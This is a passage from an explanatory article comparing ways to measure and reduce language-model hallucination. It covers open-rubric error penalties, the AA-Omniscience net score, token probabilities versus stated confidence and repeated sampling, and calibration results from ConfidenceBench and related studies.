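Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues reject this as a measure of hallucination. They point out that a model that gets every answer right but states 0% confidence each time has the worst possible calibration score, which is a fair objection to using calibration error alone. Their other example, a model that gets every answer wrong at 0% confidence and has a perfect score, is weaker. They define hallucinations as confident falsehoods, and an answer given at 0% confidence is not confident. They also argue that it may be better to withhold low-confidence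 answers, because some users ignore warnings about low confidence.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, but test-takers need to know the penalty to decide when to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state how errors and abstentions will be scored. A question might say that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero. Equivalently, it might say that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and a wrong answer earns none. Under either rubric, a model maximises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

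Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question lets a model guess when errors lose no marks and abstain when they lose many. Without that information, the model cannot determine which will score better. Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalty statements to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long told candidates about penalties for wrong answers.

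Under an open rubric, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstain otherwise, without having to give a confidence score. The preprint calls this "behavioral calibration". An examiner can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, but the model has to answer again at each one. If the model gave reliable confidence scores, an operator could apply any threshold to a single set of answers.

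### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used SimpleQA again, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.)

In the tested method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The method does not use stated confidence, so the experiment is evidence about comparing answers and stating penalties.

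They ran the test both without a rubric and with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). The table gives the average score per question at the two lowest penalties, first for a single answer and then with the comparison.

| Model | No rubric, penalty 0 | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
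| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the comparison lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the comparison cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

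With an open rubric, the comparison raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. The gain of one or two points at that setting therefore comes from having a second attempt. It shows that a developer can switch off abstention when a question calls for a guess, not that abstaining more improves accuracy.

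Telling models to guess raised accuracy most for Claude Opus 4.5, from 37% to 46%. Without a rubric, it had left about a third of the questions unanswered, so its accuracy in that condition understated how many it could answer correctly.

Stating the penalty in a rubric also helped by itself. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's single answers scored 0.18 with the rubric and 0.05 without it. But GPT-5 scored 0.28 when two of its answers were compared without the rubric. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern, while the two approaches were about equal for the other two models. Disagreement between GPT-5's answers therefore contained information about likely errors that the model did not fully use when deciding whether to answer.

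With one exception, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero with single answers, so they would have done better by never answering, even though the stakes were stated in the question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar failure when they told models about high penalties.

The models would probably be wrong less often in everyday use than in these results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of the questions were included only if they caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate.

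### Objections

*Paper close reading*, a commentary on the preprint, questions treating hallucination as binary classification when models write open-ended text. The theorem still holds, because it shows only that a model must write errors if its probabilities fail to separate valid texts from errors. It does not assume that the model classifies anything while it writes. But the objection does point to a limit on what the theorem shows about long answers, since a biography with one wrong date and a biography with ten each count as one error, as the preprint acknowledges.

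The bound also becomes weak when a question has few possible wrong answers. In the version that covers many questions, V/E becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. A single true-or-false question makes this term at least 1, which makes the bound useless for the whole set. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice tests that avoids this problem. With four options, the error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest misclassification rate that type of model can achieve.

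Kalai and colleagues point out that better models and web search don't remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. When a search finds nothing, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess. But the incentive matters less as such questions become a smaller share of the total.

More seriously, the paper does not test whether accuracy scoring causes developers to build models that guess. Its experiment shows which method a given score would favour, but not how companies choose between models or whether new scoring would change what they release. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA even though most leaderboards gave it no credit for doing so, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which benefits from an explanation that puts part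 of the blame on how others grade its models. Readers can check the proofs themselves, but this is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim about incentives.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that open rubrics are artificial, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds in exams and still guess everywhere else.

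### A public score that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published a score with an error penalty since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark, which began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but does not give the size of the penalty, so it is only partly an open rubric.

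Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, now called the net score, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

This amounts to an error penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

Unlike the false-answer rate, the hallucination rate covers only questions the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

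When *AA-Omniscience* launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, and Artificial Analysis' launch announcement (2025) put its hallucination rate at 48%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, for a net score of about −6.

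Jackson and colleagues say the benchmark measures "knowledge calibration", but they never ask a model how confident it is. The results show that some models abstain more than others, but not why. A model may have learned to refuse certain kinds of question, or it may be responding to an internal sign of doubt that it could not express accurately as a number. The grading also hides some expressions of doubt. In one of the grader's examples, a model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but names two possible people, one of whom is correct, and the grader must mark this as not attempted.

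Scores are now much higher. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the launch. However, this lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise. There is also little sign that developers have trained their models on the public tenth of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

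The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon. Claude Fable 5.2's rate follows from its other two scores. Accuracy minus the net score gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, which is 79 − 67 = 12%. The model failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

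The leading model therefore still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. It has the highest net score because there are so few such questions. The hallucination rate does not measure how much a model knows, so a model that knows almost nothing can do well on it by abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third with a rate of 8%.

Which kind of model is better depends on the penalty. Suppose a cautious model gets 30% of the questions right and 3% wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 3 ÷ 70, or about 4%. The table shows both models' scores per 100 questions, assuming each gives the same answers at every penalty.

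| Error penalty | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 27 |
| 3 | 43 | 21 |
| 9 | −29 | 3 |

The cautious model scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 once the penalty exceeds about 5.4. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated a high penalty, but the benchmark tests only one prompt.

Overall rankings have also begun to penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests in Kalai and colleagues' review that give no credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience is now one of the index's nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

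## Why not use token probabilities?

A language model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, but Xiong and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 for measuring confidence in other ways. Many commercial services returned only text, token probabilities measure how likely the next piece of text is rather than whether a claim is true, and training a model to report its confidence cost more than many researchers could afford. Other researchers have since added that training on human preferences can distort token probabilities.

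### Access

Xiong and colleagues described GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as returning only text. The older GPT-3 provided token probabilities, so they used it to compare verbalised confidence with confidence based on those probabilities.

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, still do not provide token probabilities, according to the company's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that write out their working before they answer. Some older models do provide token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from GPT-4.1, and from GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off.

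Anthropic accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores any request for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, also report that Claude does not return them.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud service in July 2025 and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply in the thread confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models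 but did not mention Gemini 4.

None of these documents explains the decision. One plausible motive is to make the model harder for competitors to copy, since token probabilities reveal more about it than its text does, but this is a guess.

The access argument doesn't apply to open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, because anyone who runs one can read every token probability. For closed models, the argument is about as strong as it was in 2023, and Google's reversal shows that a provider can also withdraw access after granting it. An operator who had built a filter on Gemini 2.5's token probabilities would have lost it by upgrading to Gemini 3.

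### Likely text and true claims

Xiong and colleagues illustrate their second reason with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so a model can give every token a high probability even though the sentence is false.

Token probabilities can still contain information about truth. A model that has read many accurate texts may give "brown" a low probability after "Chocolate milk comes from". But a score for the whole sentence can hide this. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.3 and the other five words 0.9 each. Multiplying them gives 0.18, and taking the sixth root to correct for length gives 0.75. The score hides the model's doubt about "brown" because that word has only a sixth of the weight, even though the truth of the sentence depends on it.

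Without the correction, the score mostly measures length. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3 reason step by step through school mathematics problems, and it solved 52.31% of them. Its probabilities for whole replies had an ECE of 0.5230, almost the same as its accuracy. The two figures match like this when every probability is close to zero.

Researchers can avoid both problems by using only the probabilities of the final answer's tokens, such as "35" after "Answer:". But these probabilities depend on everything the model has already written. Once its working has concluded that the robe needs 3 bolts, the model will probably give "3" a high probability in the answer, whether or not the working is correct. For GPT-3, the average AUROC of this measure was 0.62 when the model gave its guesses straight away and 0.55 when it reasoned first, although reasoning also changed which questions it got right.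 A reasoning model's answer-token probabilities might therefore be of limited use even if OpenAI released them.

A model also divides its probability among different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose it gives these probabilities to four possible replies to the robe question:

| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "2.5" | 0.40 | 2.5 bolts |
| "3" | 0.25 | 3 bolts |
| "three" | 0.20 | 3 bolts |
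| "3 bolts" | 0.15 | 3 bolts |

The most likely single reply is "2.5", which is wrong and has a probability of 0.40. The three wordings of the correct answer, 3 bolts, have a total probability of 0.60. If an operator set a threshold of 50%, the software would reject all four replies, because each one falls below it. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has a single letter.

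### Measuring meaning with token probabilities

One white-box solution is to ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability of "True", as Terven and colleagues did. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), in 2022. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalised version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. P(True) doesn't depend directly on how many ways there are to word the answer, but it needs a second call to the model.

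Another solution is to group answers by meaning, as Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar did in 2023 with a method called semantic entropy. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, and a second model checks which of them imply each other. "3" and "three" do, so they go into the same group. The researcher then adds up the probability p of each group and calculates

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

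Entropy is zero when all the probability is in one group and rises as the probability spreads across groups. The four replies in the table have an entropy of 1.32 if each is counted separately and 0.67 after grouping. If the model had produced only the three wordings of "3 bolts", the entropy after grouping would be zero, because the replies would differ only in phrasing.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, so *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) left it out of a comparison of methods that rate a single answer. The closest equivalent for one answer is the probability of its group, which is 0.60 for "3 bolts".

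Xiong and colleagues argue that stated confidence has an advantage over token probabilities because it is tied to an answer's meaning, not its wording. This is plausible, since the model can base the number on the whole answer, but the number is not guaranteed to reflect that meaning.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence, including token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence, on 11 models. A good method should give the same confidence when an answer is reworded and a different confidence when its meaning changes. Most of the methods were stable under rewording but did poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

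The usual scores can miss this failure, as Xia and colleagues show by simulating a confidence measure based only on the exact difficulty of each question, whatever the answer. Its calibration is almost perfect and its AUROC is 0.83, because answers to easy questions are more often right. Yet it would give "3" and "2.5" the same confidence on the robe question. An operator could use it to decide which questions to send to a reviewer, but not which of two answers to the same question to accept.

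### Cost

The third reason is an argument against fine-tuning, not against token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, and Xiong and colleagues point out that researchers with little computing power may be unable to do the same with a large model. Asking an existing model for a number avoids fine-tuning, but so does reading its token probabilities.

Token probabilities cost less to obtain than verbalised confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the costs for Qwen3-32B, an open model, when it sorted texts into categories. Based on the number of input and output tokens, asking for a confidence along with each category cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the category alone. Reading the category's token probability added no cost.

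Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal values whether an answer is right. This takes less compute than fine-tuning and leaves the model unchanged, so researchers with white-box access have less need for fine-tuning. The compute that fine-tuning requires therefore matters mainly to researchers who lack that access, or who want the model itself to learn to state its confidence more accurately.

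### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers turn a model into a chat assistant by training it on example replies and on people's preferences between replies. This process, which researchers often call instruction tuning, can distort token probabilities because its objective differs from that of pretraining.

Suppose that for a certain kind of question, one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%. In pretraining, a model does best by matching these frequencies, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Now suppose the developer rewards each right answer with one point. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

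0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 1. The model therefore learns to give the first answer every time, with a token probability near 100%, even though that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its pretrained state, so the effect is weaker in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research that found a similar collapse onto preferred answers. They also cite evidence that the scoring models used in this training favour confident replies whether or not they are correct.

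This concern made stated confidence look attractive early on. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on six open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They compared the base model straight after pretraining, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its usual chat template (the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking). They gave each model four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token.

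Tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but also raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat template raised the ECE further, to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models. Over both steps, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers then asked the models for their confidence in each option, using P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". These are the average ECEs for the six models:

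| Measure | Base model | Tuned model with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Tuning made all four measures worse, and stated percentages had the highest ECE before and after tuning. P(True) was better calibrated than the stated percentage in all six tuned models. These results undermine the idea that stated confidence avoids the damage from tuning.

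Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results don't refute those of Tian and colleagues, because the tests differ. Tian and colleagues measured confidence in the answers that the models gave, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence in each of four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 90% for every option would do very badly on the second test, even if 90% was about right for the answers it would choose.

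The models' bias towards their own answers also affects P(True). It rose by an average of 16 points when an answer appeared as the model's own, only slightly less than stated percentages did.

Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect of tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark, tuned versions of Qwen3 had better calibration and discrimination than base versions, for both token probabilities and stated confidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the ECE of Qwen3 4B rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after tuning. One likely reason for the difference is that the two groups calculated token probabilities differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of a single letter with no reasoning before it, while Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, including a short explanation. Tao and colleagues also excluded replies in the wrong format, which base models may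 produce more often. The finding that tuning distorts token probabilities is well supported for single answer tokens, but it may not apply to every way of using them.

Recalibration on held-out questions can correct some of the miscalibration caused by tuning, but it cannot restore any lost ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores, which do not show how much of that ability remains after tuning.

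### Comparisons of accuracy

Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on five sets of questions. They reported an AUROC of 0.522 for black-box methods and 0.605 for white-box ones, and called the gap narrow. But an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the white-box figure is almost five times as far above chance as the black-box one. Both figures are too low to be much use for choosing which answers to trust.

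The two figures also seem to come from different prompts. The 0.605 matches the score for length-corrected token probabilities when GPT-3 listed several guesses, while the 0.522 matches the average score for stated confidence across that prompt and a step-by-step one. Token probabilities scored higher than stated confidence under both prompts, by 0.605 to 0.542 with several guesses and 0.556 to 0.503 with step-by-step reasoning, but both gaps are smaller than the one between the headline figures. The comparison covered only GPT-3, which is now very old and did worse at stating its confidence than the other models tested.

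Merdjanovska and colleagues ran a more recent comparison with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They also tested a combination of the two signals. When a model writes "95%", it has given a probability to every digit that could have stood in each place, and the method uses all of them:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

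Each average weights the digits by their token probabilities. Suppose that for the tens digit, the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, so the average is 8.7. For the units digit, it gives 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, so the average is 4. The confidence is then 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91%, instead of the 95% given by the most likely digits.

The table shows results averaged over the four tasks. The accuracy–rejection area is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the operator withholds more and more of the least confident ones, and higher is better.

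| Method | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy–rejection area | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the category | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence with weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with stated confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
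| Average stated confidence over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Stated confidence had a better AUROC and ECE than token probabilities here, whereas token probabilities had the better AUROC for GPT-3. Token probabilities had the larger area under the accuracy–rejection curve because stated confidence offers few thresholds. Qwen used 8 to 12 different percentages on each task, while weighting the digits produced 630 to 2,227 different values.

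The extra values matter to an operator with a fixed target. On the film reviews, the plain percentages gave a false-answer rate of 2.1% at 76.4% coverage. Getting below 2% meant moving to the next available threshold, which cut coverage to 60.3%. With weighted digits, the operator could get below 2% at 71.9% coverage. The improvement in ranking was much smaller, and asking for two guesses gave a better AUROC and ECE without any token probabilities. Weighting the digits also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that don't provide them.

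Tao and colleagues compared 80 models and found that judging confidence from a response's wording gave better calibration and discrimination overall than using token probabilities or the confidence numbers the models stated. Another model read each response and rated how certain it sounded, from phrases such as "probably" or "might". Part of this measure's advantage with small models arose because the judging model rated badly formatted replies as uncertain, and many of those were also wrong. The comparison also put token probabilities at a disadvantage, because averaging them over a whole response gives little weight to the few tokens that decide the answer.

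### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling, which uses the share of matching answers as the confidence, also works with closed models. It partly avoids the problem of different wordings if the software counts answers with the same meaning as matches.

Measuring agreement among five answers worked well for Xiong and colleagues with GPT-3.5. It raised the average AUROC over five sets of questions to 0.730, from 0.564 when the model reasoned step by step and stated its confidence once. On school mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, but on professional law it rose only from 0.522 to 0.656. The gains level off as the number of samples grows, while the computation required keeps rising in proportion.

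A single reply can provide some of the benefit of comparing several answers. When GPT-3.5 listed several guesses with probabilities in one reply, its average AUROC was 0.652. Its ECE was 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among five answers.

In the tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, agreement had the lowest AUROC of the six methods and took four times the basic amount of computation. The type of question may explain the difference. Mistakes in a calculation can lead to many different numbers, so wrong answers tend to differ. A model that misjudges a film review has only one wrong category available, and may give that same answer every time.

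The way researchers draw the accuracy–rejection curve can also change how the methods rank. Four samples allow only a few levels of agreement, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. Joining those points with straight lines includes thresholds that don't exist. Drawn that way, agreement appears to be the best of the five existing methods, with an area under the curve of 0.808. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead, the area fell to 0.683 and agreement came last. Some published comparisons may therefore overstate how useful repeated sampling is for selective answering.

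The newest closed models allow repeated sampling but give operators less control over it. GPT-6.2 does not support the temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible service returns one answer per request, so the operator must resend the question for each sample.

### When to use token probabilities

Access and cost are practical reasons that depend on what companies sell and what researchers can afford. A company could remove the access problem by changing its service, and the cost of fine-tuning is not a reason to avoid token probabilities. The distortion from tuning also comes from current training methods. Because it affects stated confidence too, it is more a reason to test and recalibrate both measures than to prefer one.

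The argument about meaning is the only one based on principle. It is strong for long or freely worded answers, where the probability of a text clearly differs from the probability that it is true, but weak for an option letter or a category, where a single token gives the whole answer.

Token probabilities are therefore the natural starting point for an operator who runs an open-weight model and needs short answers in a fixed format, especially with many questions to answer and some held out for recalibration. They require no extra computation and allow almost any threshold. If the operator can also ask for a stated number, weighting its digits by their token probabilities is likely to work better than using either signal alone. For free text, P(True) keeps the benefits of white-box access but requires a second call.

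Operators do not have these options with GPT-6.2 or a current Claude model. They have to rely on what the model writes, either by asking it for its confidence or by comparing several of its answers.

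## How well stated confidence tracks correctness

Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness in the first broad tests. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions covering common sense, arithmetic, symbolic puzzles, business ethics and professional law. Most confidence values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. The table averages the results for the simplest prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence value together.

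| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 did best on both measures, but its AUROC was still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

### Other prompts and combined replies

Better prompts mostly improved calibration rather than ranking. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81 on school mathematics. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose to near its stated confidence, so its ECE fell. But as described earlier, it stated 100% confidence for every answer in this test, so its AUROC was 0.5.

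Xiong and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each step of their working, then multiplied the figures, so five steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 77%. No prompt worked best in every case. Self-probing gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement, while listing several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Even for GPT-3.5, the effect varied by subject. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, listing guesses cut its ECE on professional law from 0.397 to 0.167 but raised it on school mathematics from 0.101 to 0.196.

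They then took five replies from GPT-4, each listing several guesses, and tried three ways of combining them. Suppose four replies favour 3 bolts for the robe at 90% confidence and one favours 2.5 bolts at 60%. Simple agreement gives 3 bolts a confidence of 80%. Weighting the replies by their stated confidence gives 360 ÷ 420, or 86%. The third method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order of the guesses, not the percentages. It finds the probabilities that best explain how often one answer ranks above another. If 3 ranks above 2.5 in four of the five lists and there are no other guesses, those probabilities are 80% for 3 and 20% for 2.5.

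Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement. But average AUROC was almost the same for all three rules, between 0.669 and 0.676. Weighting by confidence ranked answers best on five of the six question sets, but on the sixth, school mathematics, it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41.

### ConfidenceBench

Models had improved a great deal by July 2026, when ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private so that developers can't train models on them, and are split equally into four kinds. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Mathematics questions require precise calculation, such as multiplying a certain decimal digit of one square root by another square root. Word-lookup questions ask for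 a particular word in a well-known book. "Unknowable" questions ask about things like the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One volunteer also answered them all, with internet access and one minute per question. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy.

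| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
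| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
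| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than calibrated guessing, but that comparison overstates how badly they did, because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. A model that is right about half the time starts with a higher, and so worse, score than a guesser who is right a quarter of the time. The last column shows the score each model would have got by stating one number throughout. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, and the other two did slightly better.

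The two leaders also differ in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence improved its score by 0.079, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved its score by 0.040, because more of Gemini's good result comes from accuracy. The volunteer's confidence improved their score by 0.103, more than any model's, and the volunteer also had the lowest ECE. *Confidence Bench*, an undated page on the project's website, used a different scoring system and put people far ahead of every model tested. A single volunteer's results can't settle how people in general compare with the models.

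The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the mathematics, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. (These average 66%, not the 70.5% that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report overall.) Someone with that record could score 0.157 by stating the percentage for each kind of question, without judging any question individually. This mix of questions makes part of the task easy, because a model can get a good score by recognising that any answer about a Madrid kiosk would be a guess.

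The better models usually stated 25% confidence on unknowable questions. They were right more often than that, so some of the questions must have contained clues. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or 80–100% confidence for nearly all its answers, and was very overconfident on spatial questions and word lookups. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across all models, most such refusals were on word lookups, where models objected to reproducing copyrighted text, so the benchmark partly measures caution about copyright.

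### Newer models on harder work

ConfidenceBench's July results do not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a different task, answering questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, asked six models 41 questions three times each, first with only the necessary documents and then with the whole folder.

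When given only the necessary documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was far better calibrated. It stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. When given the whole folder, Claude Fable 5 stated less than 60% confidence in six answers, five of which were wrong. But 11% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

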